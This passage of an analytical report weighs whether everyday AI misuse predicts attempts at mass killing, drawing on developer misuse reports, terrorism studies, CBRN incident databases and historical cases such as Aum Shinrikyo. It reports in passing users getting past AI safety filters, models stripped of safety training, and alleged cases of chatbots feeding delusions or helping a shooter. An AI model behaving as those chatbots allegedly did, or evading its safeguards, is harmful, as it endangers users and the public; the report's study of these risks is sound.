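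Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this researcher to two of the weakest, and the company judged that the help was mostly clerical. But Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted an entire grant application on pox viruses in about an hour for a state-associated laboratory. The filters let that through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two scientists worked on venoms and toxins with state support, largely to develop medicines. One told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports.

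The same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon, so a scientist's messages may not reveal the purpose of the work even when investigators can read all of them. The scientist may not know the purpose either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If any of the five projects belongs to a weapons programme, the intent lies with whoever commissioned it.

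Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for misuse. The search is a better basis for estimates than the five cases because it started from a fixed period and a defined set of users, not from activity that looked alarming. But it doesn't show how many of the 35 efforts were worrying, and it didn't cover terrorist groups or lone individuals.

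None of the five cases involves an amateur who wanted to make a pathogen. Anthropic designed its biology filters mainly to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons, so an amateur would normally have been refused, and investigators have little to write about a single refused question. The absence of such amateurs from these cases therefore doesn't show that few of them ask for help.

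### People who planned violence

The better records of violent users come from outside the AI companies. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, covers plots in Europe and North America in which somebody used generative AI to prepare an attack. It counts at least eleven since the start of 2025, about one every two months, and analyses twelve. It excludes the many extremists who use AI only to make propaganda. Its first example is a teenager arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack for an extremist cause. The police allege that AI played a part in the planning.

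Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists online, has a larger total. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) puts that total at 30 cases and more than 70 deaths, an average of a little over two deaths per case. One case is the car bombing that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. The group behind it was aligned with Al-Qaeda, and its engineer had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. Nobody on either list is known to have come near killing thousands. Most of these cases would fall in the rows below ten deaths in the invented country's table, and the Delhi bombing would fall in the row above.

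Both lists count plots where someone used AI, whether or not it made a difference. The Delhi engineer, for example, also had YouTube. The totals will also rise as chatbots become more common. If half the teenagers in a country use a chatbot for homework, about half of its teenage plotters will probably have one on their phones, even if they learned nothing from it. The number of AI-assisted plots could then rise for years while the total number of plots stayed the same.

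Tech Against Terrorism also tested what help AI models would give an attacker by putting almost 2,500 single questions to 27 models. About a third of the answers contained usable help, though ICCT summarised this as a third of the models. Two freely downloadable models whose safety training someone had removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent of dangerous requests. These results show how the models respond, but not whether terrorists use them.

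Organised groups have gone further than most lone plotters. Antonia Jülich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that both of the group's factions set up AI units and that Islamic State trained its commanders to get past safety filters. Members used chatbots to plan attacks, maintain weapons and build stronger explosives. One faction used AI to copy motorcycle stunts from a film so its fighters could jump trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump. Some interviewees said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI has remained conventional.

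Boko Haram used Claude, among other chatbots, but none of Anthropic's 44 cases involves the group. Its use may have fallen outside the months Anthropic covered, or the investigators may have left it out. They may also have missed it, even though the group has its own AI units and Anthropic was looking for such users.

### Do the same people appear in both roles?

If fraudsters and hackers often went on to attempt mass killing, some people should turn up in these records as both.

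Fraud and hacking overlap a great deal. One ShinyHunters affiliate also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. The Russian-speaking actor who attacked AI companies also mass-produced verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and tricked people into handing over their identity checks. State operators also combine roles. One account linked to Iran was used to compile information on American warships and to work on software for monitoring Iranians inside Iran.

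The weapons and biology cases look different. Anthropic describes no scam or break-in by the Yemen cell. The Russian drone team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. The closest thing to fraud is the Russian buyer's emails, which hid the real customers from suppliers. Anthropic describes none of the five scientists as a thief or a hacker, although they too hid their locations to get access.

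None of these eleven cases involves a known scammer or hacker, but eleven are too few to rule out a sizeable minority. Even if about 24 per cent of weapons-linked users were also scammers or hackers, a random sample of eleven would include none of them 5 per cent of the time. These cases are also far from a random sample. Anthropic's investigators did mention other work when they found it, as they did with the freelancers, so the lack of any mention of fraud is some evidence against it. However, they could see only what people did with Claude, and would not have known if a weapons engineer ran scams with another company's model.

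ICCT's dataset of plots is harder to use for this purpose. It includes people because they planned violence, and would show an earlier career in fraud only if the police had found that history and the researchers had recorded it.

Resellers can also make separate people look connected. The dating-app studio, several of the biologists and the Chinese AI developers all reached Claude through services that open accounts in bulk and rent them out. The pox-virus application came through a reseller that had more than a dozen unrelated customers and shared network connections with a ring of fake accounts Anthropic had already banned. An analyst who grouped accounts by network address might mistake a virologist and a romance scammer who used the same reseller for one customer.

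### Why the proportions mean little

Anthropic published only its most notable and novel cases, which can badly distort the proportions of different kinds of misuse. Suppose that in one year a developer shuts down 9,900 scams and 100 state operations. Most of the scams are alike, so its investigators write up five of them, along with 20 of the state operations. States then account for 80 per cent of the published cases but only 1 per cent of the total. To correct the figure, readers would have to know that a state operation was about 400 times as likely as a scam to be written up. If scams doubled the next year and the investigators again chose five, the published record would not show the increase.

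The mix of cases in OpenAI's reports shifts this way. Scams made up three of the eight cases in February and neither of the two in October. Scammers were still active in August, when the company was banning the Poipet accounts.

Some actors are also more likely than others to be noticed in the first place. Anthropic does not serve users in China, Russia or Iran, so anyone using Claude there has already broken a rule and probably used a proxy, which gives investigators a lead. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking that rule. A virologist in a permitted country could have asked the same questions with less risk of attention. Many of the cases involve Chinese, Russian and Iranian users partly because of where the company looks.

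Skilled users are also less likely to be noticed. Anthropic observes that openly stated malice often signals an unsophisticated user, because capable users make their requests look harmless. Some also do part of their work on models they run themselves, where no developer can see it. The Chinese researcher planning attacks on air defences ran one alongside Claude, and Mali's surveillance system runs entirely on local models.

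Published cases can still show that something has happened at least once, and how. The absence of a type of case can also be evidence. Investigators who look for the most notable cases would have every reason to include a user who was planning to kill thousands, unless the police asked them to wait. The absence of any such user from Anthropic's report is therefore more informative than the near-absence of scams.

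A report with no attempted mass killings is still weak evidence. The invented country's hidden group had a 1 in 5 chance each year of attempting one. Even if a developer caught and published every attempt, an eight-month report would contain none about 86 per cent of the time. If the group were ten times less likely to try, the figure would be about 99 per cent. These figures are so close that an empty report barely helps to tell which of the two groups the country has.

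## Who has attempted mass killing, and how often

No AI developer has published a case of a user trying to kill thousands of people, so most evidence about people who have tried predates chatbots. Much of it concerns chemical and biological weapons, because researchers have searched for every attempt to use them since 1900, including the failures. These attacks are only a small part of mass killing. Governments have killed far more people with bullets, bombs and famine, and the hijackers of September 2001 used airliners. But AI developers single out chemical and biological attacks in their safety policies, and several types of actor have attempted them.

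### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the standard example of an apocalyptic group. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews with its members, some of them on death row. Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. At first Asahara predicted an apocalypse that his followers could avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and finally that they should hasten it. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries.

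Aum killed individuals before it attacked crowds. When a follower drowned by accident in late 1988, Asahara had the body burned in secret. A few months later, members killed the dead man's best friend because he wanted to leave. They then killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation changed the cult's aim from surviving the apocalypse to causing one.

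Aum Shinrikyo had money and some relevant training. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Even so, the programme failed. In 1990 members drove trucks around Tokyo and its surroundings, spraying what they believed was a deadly toxin near two American naval bases, an airport and the parliament. Nobody fell ill. One member had fallen into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. An attempt with anthrax in 1993 may have killed some birds and pets. Bleek's best guess is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either organism, and he thinks it would have struggled with the later steps too.

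The cult was more successful with sarin, a nerve agent. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, reports that its attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, a total several times the casualty figure that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used.

The police had at least two chances to discover the programme. In autumn 1990 they arrested three leaders for buying land fraudulently, not knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on it. The arrests led the leaders to expect a raid, so they dismantled their weapons facilities, which delayed the biological programme until 1992. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around a cult building. Officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

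Someone looking at ordinary crime would therefore have seen a land fraud and a complaint about a smell. Japanese police handle thousands of fraud cases a year, and almost none of the suspects are making nerve agents. The murders were a much stronger warning, but police did not solve the lawyer's murder until after the subway attack.

### Salad bars and anthrax letters

The Rajneeshees, a religious group with a large commune in rural Oregon, wanted to win a county election by making other voters too ill to vote. In September 1984, members contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. About 751 people fell ill and about 45 went to hospital, according to W. Seth Carus's *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (US National Defense University working paper, 1998, last revised 2001). A nurse ran the effort and a trained laboratory technician grew the bacteria.

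Nobody died, and the attackers did not need anyone to die, so this was not an attempt at mass killing. If the same group, with the same equipment, had wanted to kill people, it would have looked for something deadlier than salmonella.

Before the poisoning, members had arranged sham marriages to keep foreign followers in the country and had fought their neighbours over land use. An official checking marriages or building permits would have found plenty of offences at the commune, but nothing to suggest that members would poison salad. After hundreds of people fell ill, public health investigators got the cause wrong, and only a criminal investigation established that the outbreak was deliberate.

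In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory and killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Some scientists still dispute the FBI's attribution. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from.

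If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the training, material and workplace that Aum had spent millions trying to assemble. He probably did not share Aum's wish for mass death. Some of the letters advised the reader to take penicillin, and prosecutors thought he wanted to revive support for his vaccine work. Investigators also reported that he had broken into sorority houses decades earlier, but nobody charged him at the time, and burglary records would not have led anyone to his laboratory. His managers and coworkers had a better chance of noticing something wrong.

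### Japan and the Soviet Union

Governments have come closest to killing thousands with disease. *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017) identifies Japan's attacks in China before and during the Second World War as the most extensive use of biological weapons on record. Those attacks killed almost all the known victims of biological warfare, most of them Chinese civilians. The Nautilus Institute's *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* conservatively estimates that Japan's experiments on captives killed more than 10,000 others.

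The Soviet Union built a far larger biological weapons programme and is not known to have attacked anyone with it. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the government set it up at about the time President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969. The Soviets then signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons but continued the programme in secret. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people.

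Historians still do not know whom the Soviet biological weapons were meant for. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes researchers who could not determine the programme's purpose, its targets or the circumstances in which Moscow might have used the weapons. Outsiders know a good deal about what the Soviet Union could have done with them, but very little about whether it would have used them. Russia's official position is that the Soviet Union had no offensive programme.

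Foreign police could not have learned about either the Japanese or the Soviet programme by tracking ordinary crimes, such as smuggling, by those countries' citizens. Japan had occupied Manchuria since 1931 and had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937, so anyone following the war knew that its army killed civilians.

Most state programmes were much smaller. Carus (2017), in *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)*, counts 23 countries that had, probably had or possibly had one, and three more that considered one but did not go ahead. He judges that only the Soviet Union and the United States could have caused casualties on the scale of nuclear weapons. Yet Japan was the country that killed on a large scale, using cruder methods, which fits the view that capability leads to mass killing only when there is a motive.

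### What the databases count

Two collections are meant to list every case. Carus researched 269 alleged cases from the twentieth century in which terrorists, criminals or covert state agents used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. He could confirm 180 that did not involve states. The table sorts them by how far the perpetrators got.

| Stage reached | Terrorists | Criminals | Unclear | Total |
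|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired and used an agent | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired an agent | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Threat or hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 | 180 |

About three-quarters of the cases were threats or hoaxes. Carus thinks that most of the unclear cases, nearly all of which were anthrax hoaxes, would count as criminal if anyone knew who was behind them.

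Most of the 56 confirmed criminals were targeting a particular person or seeking money. Seventeen wanted to commit murder, and 13 were extortionists, who usually targeted a food or grocery company. Only one extortionist had the means to carry out his threat. The criminals who used an agent generally harmed few people, although a Japanese doctor with a grudge against his hospital infected at least 66 people with typhoid and dysentery before the police arrested him in 1966.

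None of the 56 was trying to commit mass murder. Carus names only two groups that clearly were, Aum and R.I.S.E., and both were terrorist in his sense of having an ideological aim. Two young Americans founded R.I.S.E. in the early 1970s with the idea of killing most of the human race so that it could start again. They never carried out an attack.

Counting hoaxes inflates the yearly rate. Carus confirmed nine cases from the 1980s and 153 from the 1990s. Most of that increase came from unidentified hoaxers, though terrorist cases also rose, from three to 19. The number of groups known to want mass murder rose from none in the 1980s to one in the 1990s.

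The other collection is the *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database* from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It held 517 ideologically motivated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents from 1990 to 2016, ranging from successful attacks to "proto-plots" that barely got beyond an idea. Its successor, described in Binder's *Foundational Datasets* (2025), has 593 events from 1990 to 2024. Somebody carried out or attempted an attack in 284 of them. The rest were mostly plots that the police stopped or the plotters gave up.

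| Ideology | All events | Attacks and attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 |
| Cult | 44 | 27 |
| Probably criminal, possibly ideological | 43 | 12 |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 |
| Other | 36 | 22 |
| Unknown | 60 | 45 |

Formal groups account for 64 per cent of the events, individuals for 14 per cent and small independent cells for 8 per cent. START recorded 546 deaths in the 284 attacks, an average of fewer than two per attack. The true number is probably higher because 28 attacks have no reliable death toll. Only 28 attacks or attempts used a biological agent. At least 43 per cent of the attacks were in or near an active insurgency, where armed groups mostly used chemicals as another weapon of war.

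Events have become rarer since about 2000, with exceptions such as the Islamic State's campaign between 2014 and 2017. But fewer plots in this record do not always mean fewer plotters. Binder counts 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and at least 12 of those led to a plot with conventional weapons.

START has since built a separate collection of purely criminal cases. Its 71 events, nearly all from 2014 to 2023, caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. In a related database of individual perpetrators, 12 people working alone each killed five or more, and all 12 had a criminal motive. Together they killed 203 people, an average of about 17 each, which is more than died in the Tokyo subway attack. Binder points out that criminals sometimes cause heavy casualties unintentionally, through ignorance or indifference.

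These figures count against the separation argument's third premise, that the worst outcomes come almost wholly from people attempting mass killing. At death tolls in the tens, lone criminals have done as much damage as the most notorious apocalyptic cult. The premise is more secure at a thousand deaths or more, which no criminal in START's collection has approached. One criminal group released a toxic pesticide in Hawaiian nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017. It had access to a considerably more dangerous chemical through a fumigation company but did not use it, apparently because killing customers would not have served its purpose.

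Binder also finds that most ideological attackers have the same low technical skill as most criminals, so the two groups in the CBRN record differ mainly in their goals.

Both collections rely on public sources and lean heavily towards the United States, where court records are easy to obtain. *The History of Biological Weapons Use* (Carus, 2015) reports that some supposed uses never took place. Missed cases are harder to find, because a poisoner who makes an outbreak look natural never enters a database. Unlike ICCT's list of AI-assisted plots, though, these collections include people regardless of the tools they used, so they can give a rate for the whole period before AI.

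### Yearly rates from one or two cases

Aum is the only group in the record that both wanted mass death for apocalyptic reasons and attacked crowds with chemical or biological weapons. START's data cover the 35 years from 1990 to 2024, so the rate is about 0.03 such groups a year.

This estimate could easily be too high or too low, because it rests on one case. The usual way to show the uncertainty is to assume that new groups appear independently at a steady rate, and then find the rates that the record does not rule out. If the rate were 0.0007 groups a year, there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing any in 35 years, and if it were 0.16 a year, there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one or none. Every rate in between is compatible with the record, so a group like Aum might appear once in about 1,400 years or once in six. The top of this range is about 220 times the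 bottom, and that ratio is the same for a single case in a record of any length.

| What is counted | Years | Cases | Rate a year | Rates the record allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic groups that attacked, 1990–2024 | 35 | 1: Aum | 0.03 | 0.0007 to 0.16 |
| Apocalyptic groups that attacked or planned to, 1900–2024 | 125 | 2: Aum and R.I.S.E. | 0.016 | 0.002 to 0.06 |
| States that killed thousands with disease, 1915–2025 | 111 | 1: Japan | 0.009 | 0.0002 to 0.05 |

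Small choices about what to count change these numbers considerably. START's period happens to begin in the year of Aum's first attacks, which raises the rate. The longer period avoids this problem but includes decades when almost nobody outside a government could have tried. Neither collection covers chemical attacks before 1990. The Islamic State counts here as a political group because it fought for territory and ran a government, but it also talked a great deal about the end of the world. Classifying it as apocalyptic would double the first rate.

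The choice between counting groups and counting attacks matters even more. Cults made 27 attacks or attempts in START's record, or 0.77 a year. If these were independent events, the range of rates would be 0.5 to 1.1 a year. But they were not independent, since Aum caused the surge in the early 1990s, which ended when the police arrested its leaders. The narrow range reflects how active one cult was and can't be used to predict when the next one will appear.

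The rate for states also has problems. The table counts Japan's campaign once, though it was a series of attacks over several years. Adding chemical weapons would raise the rate, because Iraq's gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed several thousand people. An analyst could instead calculate a rate per programme. If Carus's 23 countries kept their programmes for an average of 20 years, which is only a guess, there was one campaign in 460 programme-years, or a chance of about 1 in 460 a year for each programme. At that rate, five programmes running today would produce a campaign roughly once in 90 years. But nobody outside a few intelligence agencies could say whether there are two programmes today or ten, and the calculation assumes that a government at peace is as likely to attack as Japan was in 1940.

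### When the count is zero

No non-state group has killed a thousand people in one CBRN attack. START counts 546 known deaths from all ideological attacks over 35 years, so no single attack came near that number. The absence of such an attack in 35 years limits how high the annual rate can be, but it doesn't mean the rate is zero.

Suppose that such attacks happen at a steady rate of λ a year, independently of each other. The chance of seeing none in T years is then e^(−λT), which shrinks as λ grows. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

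e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T

With 35 years and no attacks, the upper bound is 3/35, or about 0.086 attacks a year, which is one every 12 years. This is not a forecast, and the true rate could be anywhere below it, even a thousand times lower.

The same rule applies to proportions. None of Carus's 56 criminals wanted mass murder, so if they are typical of criminals drawn to biological agents, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 3/56, or 5 per cent, of such criminals would want it. The 56 are weaker evidence about criminals who never thought of using biological agents, and Carus advises caution in extrapolating from criminals to terrorists.

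Ruling out a low rate of attacks takes a very long record without one. The straight line through the invented country's data gave a rate of one attack with at least 100,000 deaths every 10,000 years. The country would need 30,000 years without such an attack to bring the upper bound down to that rate. Ruling out its hidden group, which has a 1 in 500 chance of such an attack each year, would take 1,500 years without one.

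The rule also assumes a constant rate. If AI has made would-be killers more likely to succeed, only the period since that change should count, and it has had no such attacks. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a little under four years ago, so counting from then gives an upper bound of about 0.75 attacks a year. Using all 35 years gives a bound almost nine times lower, but only by assuming that AI has made no difference, which is one of the things the estimate was meant to test.

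## People and groups that move between the two populations

The separation argument's second premise is that few people or groups move from everyday misuse to attempts at mass killing. This is hard to test with databases of attacks or with the logs of AI developers, who usually lose track of users after banning them. There is better evidence on four links between the two populations: criminals can turn to mass violence, a single organisation can do both, an ordinary chatbot user can become violent, and AI can give skill to somebody who already had the motive.

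### Criminals who become attackers

Aum Shinrikyo had committed land fraud and several murders before it attacked the subway, and many European jihadists had broken the law before they took up extremism. Rajan Basra, Peter Neumann and Claudia Brunner's *Criminal Pasts, Terrorist Futures* (2016) profiles 79 jihadists with criminal pasts. Forty-five had been to prison, and at least 12 of those became extremists there. Some had learned skills from crime, such as getting guns and forged documents. The paper also cites an estimate that petty crime partly funded up to 40 per cent of jihadist plots in Europe.

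The 79 profiles cannot show how common a criminal past is, because the researchers chose only people who had one, so they relied on officials for that. Among the 669 people who had left to join the wars in Syria and Iraq and on whom German police had enough information, about two-thirds already had police records. Officials in Norway and the Netherlands put the share in their countries at 60 per cent or more, and Belgium's federal prosecutor put it at about half.

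Very few people with police records left for Syria or Iraq, even though two-thirds of the 669 jihadists who went had one. Two-thirds of 669 is about 450 people. German police identify roughly two million suspects a year, so even if all 450 had come from a single year's suspects, only about 1 suspect in 4,500 would have left. The true share is lower, because far more people have a police record than appear in any one year's statistics.

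A police record does raise the odds, but they remain very low. If one in five German men of the same age had a record, which is only a guess, a man with one would have been eight times as likely to leave as a man without. The 450 Germans left over about four years, so roughly 1 suspect in 18,000 left in a given year, and many of them went to fight in a war and never attacked a crowd at home. In the invented country, the 20,000 fraudsters would together be as dangerous as the hidden group if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance a year of attempting mass killing. Even if every German departure counted as an attempt, fraudsters who made attempts at that rate would add only about one-eighteenth as much risk as the hidden group.

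Even if only 1 in 18,000 criminals turned to mass violence each year, the number of criminals would predict the number of attackers quite well as long as that rate held steady. In the same way, the number of amateur chess players helps to predict the number of grandmasters.

The share varied widely. Departures from Germany rose from very few in 2011 to hundreds a year in 2013 and 2014, then fell to very few again after 2016, while the number of criminal suspects stayed at around two million. The rise and fall followed changes in the war and in the Islamic State's recruiting, so an analyst who followed only German crime would have missed both. The fraudsters in AI developers' reports are probably even less informative than German criminals in general, since the jihadists' records were mostly for theft, drugs and violence.

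### 764 and the Com

Crime and violence seem more closely linked in the Com, a loose collection of online groups made up mainly of teenagers and young adults. In July 2025 the FBI described three overlapping strands: hackers, extortionists, and people who commit or sell violence offline. Scattered Spider, the hacking group that disrupted the casino company MGM Resorts in 2023, emerged from the Com. So did 764, which a Texas teenager started in 2021. Members of 764 gain status in the group through sextortion, threatening to release children's sexual images to force them to produce more or to injure themselves.

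Some members have also prepared for killing. In January 2025 a British court jailed Cameron Finnigan, a 19-year-old member of 764, for encouraging suicide and for possessing a terrorism manual and indecent images of a child. Michail Chkhikvishvili, a Georgian, led the Maniac Murder Cult, a neo-Nazi group whose members overlap with 764's. He pleaded guilty in New York in November 2025 to soliciting hate crimes and distributing instructions for making bombs and ricin. He had urged a supposed recruit, who was working undercover for the FBI, to hand out poisoned sweets to Jewish children. This comes close to an attempt at mass killing, from a network that police know mainly for abusing children online.

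By May 2025 the FBI had about 250 open investigations into 764 and similar groups, spread across all of its field offices. Britain's National Crime Agency reported that cases involving such networks increased sixfold between 2022 and 2024. Neither figure separates people who planned killings from those who abused children or stole data, so they can't be used to calculate how often people move between the two populations. The deaths that investigators have linked to these groups occurred one or a few at a time.

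The Com is still the best evidence against the second premise, at least for attacks with few deaths. Its chat channels include both skilled hackers and people who want to kill, and a hacker can use his skills to help them without wanting to kill anyone himself. Many members also want notoriety more than money, so they lack the fraudster's reason to keep victims alive.

That difference in motive is easy to miss in crime statistics. Gangs in West Africa also commit sextortion, but for money, and they generally lose interest in a victim who cannot pay. A child's complaint to the police might look much the same whichever group was responsible. Counting both kinds of case together would make a rise in financial sextortion look like a rise in violent extremism.

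### Organisations that do both

Few criminal gangs steal as much as North Korea's state hackers. They took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and the FBI blames them for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. A United Nations panel reported in 2024 that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. The panel said the money reportedly helped pay for weapons of mass destruction, a use that would not show in a victim's accounts.

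Criminals also move into work for states. American prosecutors alleged in 2017 that two officers of Russia's security service hired criminal hackers to help break into Yahoo accounts, and that one of the hackers used the same access to make money for himself. Other hackers combine extortion with legitimate work. One attacker in Anthropic's collection claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people for reporting security flaws, from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted.

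None of this shows everyday criminals turning into mass killers. North Korea had a nuclear programme long before it robbed cryptocurrency exchanges, and the thefts have not made its leaders more eager to use a nuclear weapon. Criminals working for Russia's security service belong with its other contractors, at least while they work for it. Hybrid groups complicate classification because a list of thefts will include some by a nuclear-armed state.

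Cryptocurrency thefts may also offer a little evidence about the risk of mass killing. If stolen cryptocurrency pays for warheads, a year of large thefts is a reason to expect more warheads. It is much weaker evidence about whether anybody will launch one.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

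OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then examined it. OpenAI banned the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others before referring a user to the police, and it decided that the account did not meet that standard.

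Victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district have sued OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports allegations in some suits that the company's global affairs team overruled such advice. OpenAI denies those claims. In November 2026 it asked a federal judge to dismiss 41 suits, arguing among other things that it had no duty to alert the police.

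Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT after the ban. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company found a second account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary added that under its revised rules OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it came across it today. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on part of the chat history, reports that Van Rootselaar moved to the second account soon after the ban and used ChatGPT to discuss firearms, explosives and imagined mass shootings. The chatbot refused some of her requests and helped with others.

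OpenAI's lawyers give a different account of her chats. According to Infobae's summary of their filing, she sent an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 and about three a day from November, and none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Mother Jones reports that she discussed schools and shopping malls with the chatbot as possible targets, which is consistent with the filing if she never named the school. If the lawyers' figures are right, she used the chatbot least in the last months before the attack, so a drop in suspicious messages doesn't show that the danger has passed.

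The evidence suggests that the Tumbler Ridge shooter already belonged to the violent group when OpenAI first noticed her, rather than moving into it from everyday misuse. CityNews' *New details in extensive FBI account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., mass shooting* (2026) reports that she had spent time in an institution after setting fire to her room. The gaming platform Roblox had banned her over a game that simulated a mass shooting, and police had visited her home several times over mental health concerns. The FBI alleges that James Bryant, an online friend in Washington state, talked to her every day for six months, gave her tactical advice and helped her test a livestream. Bryant has pleaded not guilty.

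Her account looked like everyday misuse mainly because so many other people write about violence to a chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, also relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes a Texas teenager who spent hours at a time role-playing a shooting of his classmates. He uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. His account looked at least as dangerous as Van Rootselaar's. OpenAI did not report him either, and employees know of no violence by him since.

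Counts of such users depend heavily on company policy. OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to Mint. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports more than 200 in three months and notes that the company gave no baseline. That pace would mean at least 800 referrals a year, 27 to 53 times as many as before. OpenAI had loosened its criteria in the meantime, which probably explains most of the increase, so referrals are not a reliable count of would-be killers.

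The Van Rootselaar case shows that chatbot logs can contain early evidence of an attack with ordinary weapons. ICCT's list of at least eleven AI-assisted plots also supports this. For shootings, then, both kinds of user appear in a developer's own records. But no public evidence suggests that Van Rootselaar tried to get a weapon that could kill thousands.

### The claim that a chatbot supplied the motive

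A lawsuit against Google concerns Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who worked in his father's debt-relief business in Florida. He began using the company's chatbot, Gemini, in August 2025 for things like travel planning. His family alleges that after he switched to its voice mode, Gemini claimed to be conscious and in love with him and convinced him that federal agents were watching him. According to the suit, on 29 September it sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck supposedly carrying a humanoid robot, along with any witnesses. No truck came. He killed himself soon afterwards, and the family alleges that Gemini encouraged him to.

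The New Republic reports that Google replied that the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play, and that its models are "not perfect" despite its efforts to keep users grounded in reality. Both the magazine and the lawsuit call the airport trip an attempted mass-casualty attack. That is a broad use of the term, since even on the family's account, which no court has yet tested, the target was one vehicle and whoever happened to be near it.

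An earlier British case did go to court. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in 2023. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion on the chatbot app Replika, which reportedly encouraged his delusions. The Queen was his only intended victim, so this was not an attempted mass killing.

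If the Gavalas allegations are true, they matter more to the separation argument than their number suggests. The argument assumes that actors have their motive before they use a chatbot. If a chatbot can create a violent motive in an ordinary user, motive is partly a shared factor, and everyday records would bear on how many attackers there are. A developer could measure how often its model plays along with users' delusions, just as it measures how often its safeguards fail.

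The New Republic argues that even a tiny rate of such cases matters when ChatGPT alone handles more than 2.5 billion prompts a day. That scale also makes the evidence hard to interpret, because any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are developing a psychotic illness, and a few of those would have become violent anyway. Two cases are not enough to separate the chatbot's effect from that of the illness, which would take a comparison of similar patients who did and did not talk to chatbots. Such a person would also be unlikely to have the laboratory needed to kill thousands.

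### Skill for people who had only the motive

People who already want to commit mass killings might also learn the skill they lack from AI. Researchers call this kind of gain "uplift" and have begun to measure it with randomised trials.

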